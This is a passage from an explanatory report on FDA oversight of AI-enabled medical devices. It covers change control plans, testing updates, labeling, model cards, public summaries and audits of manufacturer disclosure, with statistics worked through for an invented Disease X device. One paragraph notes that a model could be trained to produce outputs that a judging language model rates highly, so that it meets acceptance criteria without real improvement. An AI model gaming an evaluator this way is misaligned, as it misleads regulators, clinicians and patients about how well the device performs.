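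The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better monitoring methods. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency observed that companies evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures and data sources companies and hospitals use to monitor devices, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. It particularly wanted methods already in use on a large scale. The agency stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked about monitoring again, this time for generative AI devices.

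## Getting future model changes authorized in advance

A company will usually want to retrain its model when the model gets worse or when it has collected new data. Retraining may take days, but getting the result authorized can take most of a year. Tempus AI waited 270 days for its 510(k), and a company that retrains every quarter would have two or three newer versions ready by then. Most AI models on the market are "locked", meaning they stay as they were at authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI that changes after release. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) removes the wait for changes that the company can describe in advance.

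### When a change needs a new submission

A company with a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change to the intended use. The same rule covers De Novo devices. The threshold is lower for PMA devices, which need a supplement to the approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

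The company makes this decision itself. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to 510(k) devices suggests a series of questions, which look roughly like this for the invented pneumothorax software.

| Question | If the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen security, with no other effect? | Document it | Stronger encryption |
| Does it only return the device to the specifications the FDA cleared? | Document it | A fix for a bug that delayed flags |
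| Could it create or worsen a risk of significant harm, or call for a new or altered safeguard? | File a new 510(k) | Removing the check that rejects side views |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance tied to the intended use? | File a new 510(k) | Retraining the model, or moving the threshold |

The company compares the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, since several small changes can add up to a significant one. Retraining nearly always raises the last question, because its purpose is to change which patients the software flags. If a change needs no submission, the company records its reasoning in the quality system and releases the new version. (PMA holders also report such changes to the FDA periodically.)

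### Section 515C and the guidance

On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement does not need one if it is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require the plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended, and performance requirements for each change. The device must stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The law is not limited to AI.

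Section 515C covers 510(k) and PMA devices. For a De Novo device, the FDA authorizes the plan under its De Novo powers and expects to write special controls for it, as it did for Caption Health's software.

The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, unlike the January 2025 draft guidance on the rest of the file. FDA first issued it on December 4, 2024, and reissued it on August 18, 2025, apparently with little change of substance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, flowchart and six scenarios as the 2024 text, on the same pages. The 2024 text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the most likely edits are to references of that kind. Companies should cite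 the August version.

The company puts the plan in its own section of the submission, with a title and version number that the FDA repeats in its authorization letter. The FDA must be satisfied with every change in the plan before it authorizes any of them. If a problem with the plan can't be resolved, the company can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. The FDA must also refuse a plan in a PMA if the company's manufacturing does not meet the quality system rules, and it may refuse one in a 510(k) if failures to meet those rules could seriously endanger health.

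A company must make a full submission to add a plan to a device already on the market. It can't use a special 510(k), a faster process for certain changes to a company's own device. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA's electronic form rejects attempts to do so. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the company may be able to amend it through a special 510(k).

### Which changes fit

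The first part of a PCCP, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the company expects afterward. The FDA recommends that companies include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. "We will retrain the model on X-rays from the machines already listed, to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within two percentage points of the original" is much closer to what the agency wants than "We will improve the model as new data become available," which is too vague for a reviewer to assess.

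Changes suitable for advance authorization include improving performance by retraining on the same kind of input, making the device compatible with new equipment, and improving performance for a particular group of patients within the authorized population. The FDA uses hypothetical devices to illustrate the limits on these changes.

| Device | Fits its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
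| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity held within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Software that analyzes skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A thermal camera, or a version that advises patients directly |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at the sites concerned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
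| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Flagging pneumothorax as well |

In the feeding tube example, the pneumothorax function is as accurate as the original one, but the company still has to file because the plan doesn't mention the new function. The same applies to a company that retrains ultrasound software and wants to advertise better results in a group of children whom the indications already cover.

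Changes to the indications for use rarely belong in a plan, because the FDA finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. The FDA allows a few such changes, such as specifying that clinicians may use the device with an additional component.

### Automatic updates and local versions

The company must state how often it will update the model and whether people or software will carry out each update. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software changes the model without anyone approving each release, but regards them as more complex. It suggests limiting how far the model may change and advises companies to discuss such plans with the agency before filing. In all six of the FDA's scenarios, the manufacturer makes and tests the change itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance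 monitoring* (2026) cautions that a PCCP is not blanket permission for a model to keep learning by itself.

Updates can also differ between hospitals. The company then explains which local conditions justify a separate version, and each hospital's labeling should describe the version it has. Local versions are attractive because models often perform worse on a new population, but a single hospital may not have enough patients to test its own version. Suppose the fictitious Disease X device has a true sensitivity of 84% and the lower limit of its confidence interval must be at least 75%. By the usual sample-size formula, the company needs about 165 patients with the disease for an 80% chance of passing. A hospital that sees ten such patients a month would take more than 16 months to reach that number, and the company couldn't use any of those patients for training.

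### The modification protocol

The second part of the plan, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change. It has four components. A table should show which methods apply to which change.

**Data.** The company explains how it will collect new data, establish the reference standard, and keep test patients separate from training patients. It also says how newer data will supplement or replace older data as patients and equipment change. The FDA asks how the company will prevent its developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, because reuse can make a device look more accurate than it is. Suppose engineers produce 20 equally good versions and release the one that scores best on the same 600 patients with the disease. Luck alone could make its sensitivity look as much as three percentage points too high, though less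 if the versions tend to miss the same patients.

**Retraining.** The company identifies which parts of the software may change and justifies any change to the model's architecture. It also states how it will limit overfitting and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed date or signs of data drift.

The protocol gives the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for testing each update. The company tests the new version against both the original device and the latest release, because either comparison alone could miss a loss in performance. For example, if each update were compared only with the previous release and could lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. The company also checks functions that the update was not supposed to affect.

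The company describes how it will install the update, whether users can decline it, what happens to those who keep the old version, and how it will monitor the new one. The FDA also asks whether the company can return devices to the previous version if something goes wrong.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been updated under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the two versions in subgroups to check that no group's results worsened by more than an allowed margin.

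### The impact assessment

In the third part, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It compares the original device with a version with only that change. Then it considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes them all.

Two changes that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose the Disease X plan allows the company both to retrain the model and to add a new ECG recorder. If the company tests the recorder first and retrains the model later, the test results apply only to the old model. The retrained model might rely on fine details of the signal that the new recorder filters out. The plan should therefore require the company to retest every compatible recorder after each retraining.

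Some of this information will already be in the risk management file. The company can refer the reviewer to it instead of repeating it.

### Adding a fifth ECG recorder

The Disease X device works with four recorders, A to D. Suppose its plan lets the company add a fifth, recorder E, without changing the model. The company collects ECGs made on recorder E at hospitals that supplied no training data, and uses heart ultrasounds to establish who has the disease. It may release the change only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 75%, as the original study required.

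| Patients with the disease | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval (Wilson) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 480 | 80% | 76.6% to 83.0% | Pass |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | Fail |

With the Wilson formula, the lower limits work out as follows:

600 patients: (0.8 + 0.0032 − 0.0322) / 1.0064 = 0.766

100 patients: (0.8 + 0.0192 − 0.0807) / 1.0384 = 0.711

The smaller test's 100 patients are too few to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, so its result doesn't show that the software works badly with recorder E. To pass, the software would have to flag 84 of 100 patients, or 471 of 600. If its true sensitivity is 80%, it has about a 19% chance of passing the smaller test and an 83% chance of passing the larger one.

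The plan should set the number of patients in advance. If the company could repeat the 100-patient test on new patients until the software passed, a device with a true sensitivity of only 75% would have roughly a one in five chance of passing within ten attempts.

The 75% rule is also too weak by itself. The software flagged 84% of patients with the disease in the original study, so 80% on recorder E may be a real decline. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. In its own scenarios, the FDA expects new cameras and X-ray machines to perform statistically as well as the old equipment. The company could also require the upper limit for the loss of sensitivity to be at most five points, in which case even 480 of 600 would fail. Recording each patient on both an old recorder and recorder E would make the comparison more precise. The company also needs a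 limit on false alarms, because software can reach almost any sensitivity by flagging more people.

### If the test fails

The protocol should state that if the company can't resolve a failure, it will record the failure and not release the change. The company may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a technician attaching the electrodes incorrectly. If the flaw is in the plan itself, such as a sample of only 100 patients, the company would probably have to get an amended plan authorized or file a new 510(k) for recorder E.

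A company breaches the plan if it releases a change that failed one of the plan's tests. The device would then generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, so it could be seized and the company could face an injunction. Failing a test is not itself a breach, and neither is deciding never to use the plan.

A company can also breach its plan by departing from the agreed method. If the plan named ultrasound for confirming the disease and the company used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) instead, it would probably need a new submission, even though MRI might be more accurate.

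### Records, versions and notices to users

Suppose recorder E passes every test in the plan. The company still has to document the change in its quality system. A useful record would include:

- the old and new version numbers, and the version of the plan that allowed the change
- the test data, the results and the criterion for each measure
- the reason the change fits the plan, and who approved it
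- the labeling that changed, and when each customer received the update

The company must keep these records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years after release. If the device has to carry a unique device identifier (UDI), the code that identifies a particular version or model, the new version needs a new one.

The FDA recommends telling users from the start that the device has an authorized plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the labeling should describe what the company changed and how, the data behind the change, and the device's current performance. It should not mention planned changes that the company hasn't released. A clinic that saw recorder E in the instructions too early might start using it. A notice for this update could read:

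> Version 1.1 works with recorder E. In a test on that recorder, the software flagged 480 of 600 patients with Disease X (80%; 95% confidence interval 76.6% to 83.0%). In an earlier study on recorders A to D, it flagged 84%. The model is the same as in version 1.0. Do not use recorder E until you have installed this update.

The software should also show its version next to each result. If a patient's result changes from one year to the next, the doctor needs to know whether the cause is a change in the heart or a software update. The FDA asks companies whether they will run old recordings through an updated model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

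When the company files a submission for another change, it summarizes the updates it has already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review again whether those updates were adequate. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized before the updates, which may be easier than comparing it with the improved version on sale. Once a later 510(k) covers the updated version, that version can also serve as a predicate.

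### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. They found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. The first plan came in the third quarter of 2023.

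The researchers also checked what the FDA's public documents disclose about each plan.

| Information disclosed | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the company will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For about a dozen of the 43 devices, the public record lacks at least one of these elements, though the submission may include it. Even where the documents mention a protocol, they may not show how strict it is.

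Of the documents that describe how users will hear about changes, 70% mention revised labeling or instructions for use, 33% mention notices in the software, 30% mention direct messages and 18% mention release notes. Just over half the companies plan to use at least two methods. Clinicians who already know the product have little reason to reread the manual, so revising it is a weak way to announce a change.

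Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. Timing may be part of the explanation, since the final guidance came out in December 2024, almost two years into the three-year study period. Some companies may also have had no change in mind that was worth the extra work. The study counted plans, not the updates made under them, so it doesn't show how often companies use their plans.

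### Are the plans too narrow or too opaque?

A plan helps only with changes that the company can foresee when it files. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee them, which is also a concern in Europe, where lawmakers are considering similar plans. The law firm Ropes & Gray says it is unclear how many changes, and what kinds, the FDA will accept. Preparing a plan takes a lot of work up front and doesn't guarantee faster updates later, and because the FDA relies on individual meetings, different companies could get different advice. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported that it was hard to tell whether the plans were saving time.

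The reply is that a plan's narrow scope makes it reasonable to skip a later review. The FDA can judge whether 600 patients are enough to test a new recorder, but it can't judge a change that nobody has described. The agency also accepts that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. Even a narrow plan may be better than none. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep beneficial updates from patients. These arguments justify limiting what a plan covers, but they don't excuse inconsistent advice. Published examples of plans that the FDA has accepted and refused would help make that advice more consistent.

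The guidance also has a gap where companies use one AI model to judge another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA sets no validation thresholds for a language model that chooses which update is better. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change selected this way. This seems sensible, because otherwise a company could meet its acceptance criteria by training a model to produce outputs that the judging model rates highly.

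The complaint about opacity is harder to answer. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates, but companies can leave out confidential details. The summary also describes the plan before the company has used it. Users should receive the results of later tests, but the guidance doesn't recommend publishing them, so a hospital comparing products may have only the figures for the original version. Protecting a model's design is a fair reason to keep some of the protocol private, but not to withhold the sensitivity of the version now on sale, because a competitor could not use that figure to copy the model.

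## Informing users and the public: labeling, summaries and model cards

Suppose the fictitious Disease X device had performed poorly in patients under 40. (The FDA's sample reports no such problem, so these numbers are invented.) Of the 250 test patients under 40 who had the disease, the software flagged 175, a sensitivity of 70% (95% interval, 64.1% to 75.3%). Overall sensitivity was still 84%, and excluding the under-40s would raise it only to 84.7%. A cardiologist with a 30-year-old patient needs the 70% figure. The company has it, but it can be left out at several points before the information reaches the cardiologist.

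| Document | What it should contain | How the result gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Test report, for the FDA | 175 of 250, with the interval | The company reports a wider age band, such as everyone under 60 |
| Risk file, for the FDA | Missed disease in young adults, with its own control | The company counts it among false negatives in general |
| Labeling | The result by age, and a plain statement of the limitation | It sits in a long table in a manual that few people open |
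| Result screen | A caution when the patient is under 40 | "Not likely" appears with the same wording for every patient |
| Public summary | The result by age | The company mentions a difference between age groups but gives no figures |

A wider age band can hide the software's weaker performance in patients under 40. If 1,550 patients aged 40 to 59 had the disease and the software found 84.5% of them, the figure for everyone under 60 would be 82.5%, which is unlikely to raise questions. Real summaries also leave out such details, as Bunkerhill's does for older patients.

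### What labeling must contain and what it should

FDA regulations require labeling with directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes. For a prescription device, the directions must be adequate for a licensed practitioner and include any relevant hazards and precautions. That is probably the strongest legal reason to mention the under-40s. The rules don't mention AI. In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests that clear information about the model and its performance could be one way to satisfy them, and recommends that labeling cover:

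- the fact that the device uses AI, and how the AI serves the intended use
- the inputs, the compatible equipment, how to prepare the data, and what happens if an input is missing
- what the output means, how to use it, and how much of the task the device automates
- the model's architecture, in general terms
- the development data, including sources, sites, size, demographics and reference standard
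- the test data, with the study's design, endpoints and acceptance criteria
- performance with confidence intervals, for important groups of patients, sites and equipment, and at each threshold that users can choose
- all known limitations
- how to install and customize the device, and how to tell which setting is active
- tools for monitoring performance, if the device is safe only when users monitor it

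The entry on limitations also covers those too mild for a formal warning, such as a training set with only a few cases of a rare form of a disease. A doctor who knew this might double-check when the software suggests that form.

If a device is meant for patients or caregivers, the draft also calls for material at a suitable reading level, or an explanation of how they will manage without it. Patients count as users if they make decisions based on the output, even if someone else operates the device. It is unclear whether this covers a patient who has to decide whether to have a heart scan after their doctor uses the Disease X software. The 2025 paper *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* argues that existing labels and cards often overlook such people. Patients have had no equivalent of the "model facts" label proposed for clinicians some time ago.

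Most of the AI-specific content is therefore only recommended, unless special controls make it compulsory for a device type.

| Document | Required | Recommended in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Adequate directions for safe use, a unique device identifier where that rule applies, and anything the special controls specify | The AI-specific facts listed above |
| 510(k) summary | Enough detail to explain why the FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate | The class of model, both datasets and their demographics, how the company kept them apart, and plans for updates |
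| Model card | Nothing | A card in the labeling, the summary or both |

In June 2024, the American, Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles that address how information reaches people. They define transparency as the degree to which a manufacturer clearly communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, where available, its logic. The principles cover six questions: who needs the information, why they need it, what they need, and where, when and how to present it.

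Different readers need the under-40 result in different forms. A hospital's purchasing committee needs the full table before it signs a contract. The cardiologist needs one sentence on the screen when a negative result appears for a young patient. The patient may need to hear from the cardiologist that the software often misses the disease at that age. The FDA draft also tailors information to the reader, and it recommends planning for this at the design stage because adding information to a finished interface may require retesting the device.

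### The public summary

All three main routes to market can lead to a public document. After a PMA approval, the FDA publishes a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind the decision. After a De Novo decision, it publishes a summary of the scientific evidence. In a 510(k), the company chooses between a summary and a statement.

If a company chooses to submit a 510(k) summary, the company writes it and the FDA posts it. The summary identifies the predicate device, describes the new device and its intended use, compares the two devices' technology, and summarizes the tests that support the comparison.

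With a 510(k) statement, the company instead promises to send a copy of the submission's safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing, within 30 days. It may first remove patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In principle, a persistent reader could learn more from the copy, because it should include the actual test results and any adverse safety information. But the reader has to know about this right, find the company's address and wait, so the statement is a poor substitute for a document that anyone can download. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies that choose a statement to provide the same AI-specific information as the others.

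A device exempt from the 510(k) requirement has no submission and therefore no summary. If the FDA finalizes its proposal to exempt certain types of radiology software, the public will lose this source of information about new products of those types.

The draft includes subgroup performance in its list of contents for labeling, but not in its list for the public summary. The summary list includes the demographics of the patients in each dataset and measures of statistical confidence, but a company could supply these without giving any results by age, including the under-40 result. The FDA evidently expects subgroup results, since the Disease X sample has tables of results by age, race, recorder and hospital. The final version could easily add them to the summary list.

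Companies may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary. FDA regulations define a trade secret, broadly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. A loss function or a data-cleaning method might well qualify. Confidential commercial information is valuable business information of a kind that companies customarily keep private.

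It is hard to see how a sensitivity of 70% in young adults could be a trade secret, because it is not a method of making anything. Whether it falls into the other category is less clear, because that depends partly on custom. If most manufacturers don't publish results by age, a company can argue that such results are customarily private. That argument weakens once many competitors publish theirs.

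### The FDA's example model card

Model cards come from machine learning research. The FDA includes a blank example in the draft and a completed one for the Disease X device. It does not require a card or any particular format, and it warns that the example "should not be considered a template". Companies short of time will probably use it as one anyway, so its weaknesses matter.

| Part of the card | Fields | Entries for Disease X |
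|---|---|---|
| Device information | Name, version, date and architecture | Version 1.0.1, December 2023, a convolutional neural network |
| Regulatory status | Authorization status and file number | None, because only cards outside the public summary need this |
| Description | Users, intended use, indications, instructions, benefits and limits, place in the workflow, inputs and outputs, degree of automation | Health care professionals; screening before a possible heart scan; useful where heart imaging may not be available |
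| Performance and limitations | Accuracy with intervals, known biases and failures, precision, gaps in the data, limits of the tests, unsuitable inputs, evidence, checks against users' needs | Four accuracy measures with intervals, from 25,000 patients; which patients the study excluded |
| Risk management | Risks, information that could affect patients, computing needs, local testing, monitoring, reporting of failures, changes, security weaknesses, communication, software quality | A one-month local trial; a performance check every six months; reports that all sites can see |
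| Development | Source, type, size and quality of the training data, the reference standard, how well the data represent patients | 30,000 patients from two hospital networks; 87% sensitivity on development data |

The completed card is about three pages long. It leaves the entries for computing needs and software quality blank and has nothing on precision. It gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55.3% but not how common the disease was among the test patients, so a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease could easily expect a much higher PPV than it would get.

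Patients under 40 appear in one place, under risk management. The card notes that they made up only 10% of participants, so the model's performance for them may not be "fully characterized". This is an odd choice of warning. Patients in their forties also made up 10% and get no mention. In the summary's own table, sensitivity was 84.9% for the under-40s, slightly better than for patients overall. The lowest figure for any age group was 82.1%, for patients over 79, whom the card omits. A reader with only the card would worry about the wrong patients. (The differences are small and the sample has no intervals for them, so in a real study they might be due to chance.)

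If the device really did have a sensitivity of 70% in young adults, the card should put that next to the overall figures:

> In patients under 40, the software flagged 175 of 250 people with Disease X (70%; 95% confidence interval 64.1% to 75.3%). Overall, it flagged 84% of people with the disease. Do not use a negative result to decide against a heart scan in this age group.

Pacemakers raise a similar problem. The study excluded patients who had one, and the card lists this among the exclusion criteria. But the indications cover patients above the age of 22 without mentioning pacemakers, and the card does not state that the software is untested in people who have them. Users need to know what the study's exclusion criteria mean for their own patients.

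The local testing described in the card also needs numbers. If a hospital saw ten patients with the disease during the one-month trial and the software flagged eight, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 49% to 94%. The trial would usefully show whether the software works with the hospital's computers, but it would reveal almost nothing about missed cases and nothing about patients under 40. The automated check every six months can't count missed cases that nobody found.

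### Do labels and cards improve understanding?

In the draft, the FDA claims research has shown that a model card can increase users' trust and understanding, and that suitable information can more than double their willingness to use a device. It cites no study for either claim.

Research on patients is mostly about trust. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* describes a survey of 340 US patients, recruited through a website for research volunteers, who judged simulated labels for an AI heart device. In one experiment, they compared 16 pairs of labels that varied in eight types of information and indicated which they would trust and accept. In another, each patient evaluated four randomly assigned prototype labels on criteria including how well they informed a decision and built trust. People who volunteer for research may be more comfortable with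 medical technology than most patients.

*From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, describes research presented at an FDA webcast in January 2026. In that research, telling patients about regulatory approval, performance, a clinician's oversight and the added value of AI increased trust by 14% to 19% and willingness to use the device by 13% to 18%.

These results only weakly support using model cards as a safety measure. A label that raises trust helps if the device is good but could do harm if it is poor. In the example, a patient under 40 who understood the device's label should trust a negative result less. Patients' ratings of how informative a label is can't show whether they would draw that conclusion.

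Clinicians may rely on a model before they know how it was developed. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) reports a study in which clinicians chose cancer treatments using results from a randomized trial and estimates from a machine learning model. They were likely to follow the model's estimates even before they received information on how its developers had trained or validated it. Individual clinicians probably can't be expected to appraise every model, according to the paper, which recommends regulatory screening, better training, and interfaces that show uncertainty or warn when a patient is unlike those in the training data. For the Disease X device, such a warning would appear on the result screen for patients under 40.

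Testing a card directly would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give half of a group of cardiologists the card and the other half only the usual instructions, then compare the share in each half who order a scan for a high-risk 30-year-old with a negative result. If the card raised that share from 40% to 60%, a test with about 97 cardiologists in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A manufacturer could run this test as part of its usability work.

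### Source attributes in health records

Until recently, a separate US rule was moving toward more disclosure. The health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

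Under the rule, known as HTI-1, developers who supplied a predictive tool with their certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. A predictive tool here is one that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. It might warn of sepsis or estimate a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the developer, who paid for the work, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and the training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Developers had to comply by December 31, 2024, and also had to manage the tools' risks.

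On December 29, 2025, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revising seven, and ending the model card requirement. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General (2026) argued for keeping the requirement and compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

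ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 28, 2026. It removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC abandoned most of its proposed removals, but it still removed the source attributes and the duty to manage risk. Both requirements end on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

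According to Nonalgorithmic, the office had three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians. The office acknowledged that transparency was valuable but went ahead with the removal.

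Few doctors read the 31 facts at the bedside, which is a good reason to stop showing them all there but not to stop producing them, because a hospital committee might read them once and protect thousands of patients. The argument that the FDA handles safety is also incomplete, because many decision-support tools in health records are outside FDA review, and the agency only advises their developers to document them.

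The change doesn't affect the labeling of AI-enabled devices. For other tools, a hospital can still ask in its purchase contract for the 31 facts and require an update with each new version, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large academic center can probably insist on these terms, while a small rural hospital may have to take what the supplier offers.

### How much should companies have to publish?

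The draft reports that the public has "consistently called for" more information about how the FDA decides on AI devices and how manufacturers design and test them. At an October 2021 FDA workshop, patients voiced concerns about the use of AI in their care. The argument for publishing more is that doctors, hospitals and researchers can't check unpublished claims. Without that information, a hospital with many young patients may choose the wrong product, and an outside researcher can't notice that several ECG devices perform poorly in the same age group.

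Manufacturers worry that competitors will copy their products and that users will get more information than they can absorb. The fear of copying is reasonable for some parts of the file. Publishing the full model description would give away years of work, and even a list of training hospitals could help a rival, who might approach the same hospitals for data. Results by age could embarrass a company or give a competitor's sales staff something to quote, but they would not help anyone build the product.

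A better objection to publishing subgroup results is that it could discourage companies from looking for weak ones. A company that tests its device in many groups will probably find one where it performs poorly and have to publish that result, which a company that tests in few groups can avoid. The remedy is to ask every manufacturer of a device type to publish results for the same groups, with the number of patients in each, and to print "not tested" for any group without results. Special controls could require this.

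The FDA cautions that additional information can detract from understanding, but this depends on where the information appears. The agency recommends digital cards with sections that readers can expand as needed. With such a card, a doctor treating a patient under 40 could see one line about that age group, and a hospital committee could open the full table behind it. Cutting the table from the public summary would save doctors little reading, because they seldom read public summaries.

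## How much manufacturers disclose in practice

Several research teams have checked hundreds of public summaries for facts that a hospital would want before buying a device. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* that the summaries average 11 pages, while a full submission often has hundreds. Roughly half of the summaries describe a clinical study, and between a fifth and a quarter give the device's sensitivity. Far fewer show how well the device works in women, older people or ethnic minorities.

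### What the summaries contain

The newest audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), covers devices authorized from 2021 to 2025. Salih, Díaz and colleagues searched 1,105 summaries for keywords such as "bias" and "usability". Seven researchers then judged whether each passage offered real evidence on one of six principles of trustworthy AI.

| Principle | Evidence that counted, for example | Share of 519 summaries | Share of all 1,105 |
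|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, or handling of noise and missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Testing at several institutions or on external data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Usability tests, or feedback from clinicians | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records of where the data and model came from | 8.3% | 3.9% |
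| Explainability | Heat maps or highlighted regions | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The last column gives percentages recalculated from all 1,105 summaries. The researchers excluded 586 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them, and based the published percentages on the other 519. A measure of how much companies disclose should include those 586. With them included, about 65% of summaries have no evidence on any of the six principles, compared with the published 24.7%. No summary covered all six.

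Two audits from 2025 looked for more basic facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices authorized between September 1995 and July 2023, with six people extracting the data. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. It gave most results as shares of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, so the table converts these to shares of all 903.

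| Information in the summary | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study | – | 55.9% |
| The study's design | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| Prospective data | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Sample size | 46.7% | – |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% | – |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 20.3% |
| Specificity | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| Information by sex | 7.1% | 16.1% |
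| Information by age | 5.4% | 13.0% |

Where summaries did give numbers, the typical study was small. The median was 300 participants and four sites, although sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160. Only 31 of the 691 summaries described the demographics of the study population, and in 13 of those, members of racial or ethnic minorities made up less than 20% of participants. (Lin and colleagues are inconsistent about the sample size. In their opening summary, they call it the training sample and count 385 devices without one. In the results, it is simply the sample size, and the count is 368, which matches the percentage.)

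Summaries for recent devices report demographics somewhat more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Of these, 15.5% had a summary that reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth had one that gave both sensitivity and specificity.

The AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting (ACTR) score is based on 17 categories covering how a company developed its model and how well the model performs. Across 1,012 summaries of devices authorized up to December 2024, the average score was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure.

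### Less to audit in Europe

A researcher repeating this work in Europe would have trouble finding the documents. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) explains that European law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implantable devices and those in class III, the highest risk class. Most AI products are in neither group. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, recorded whether a product was software but not whether it used AI. Windecker and colleagues noted in 2025 that Europe still had no dedicated public list of AI devices.

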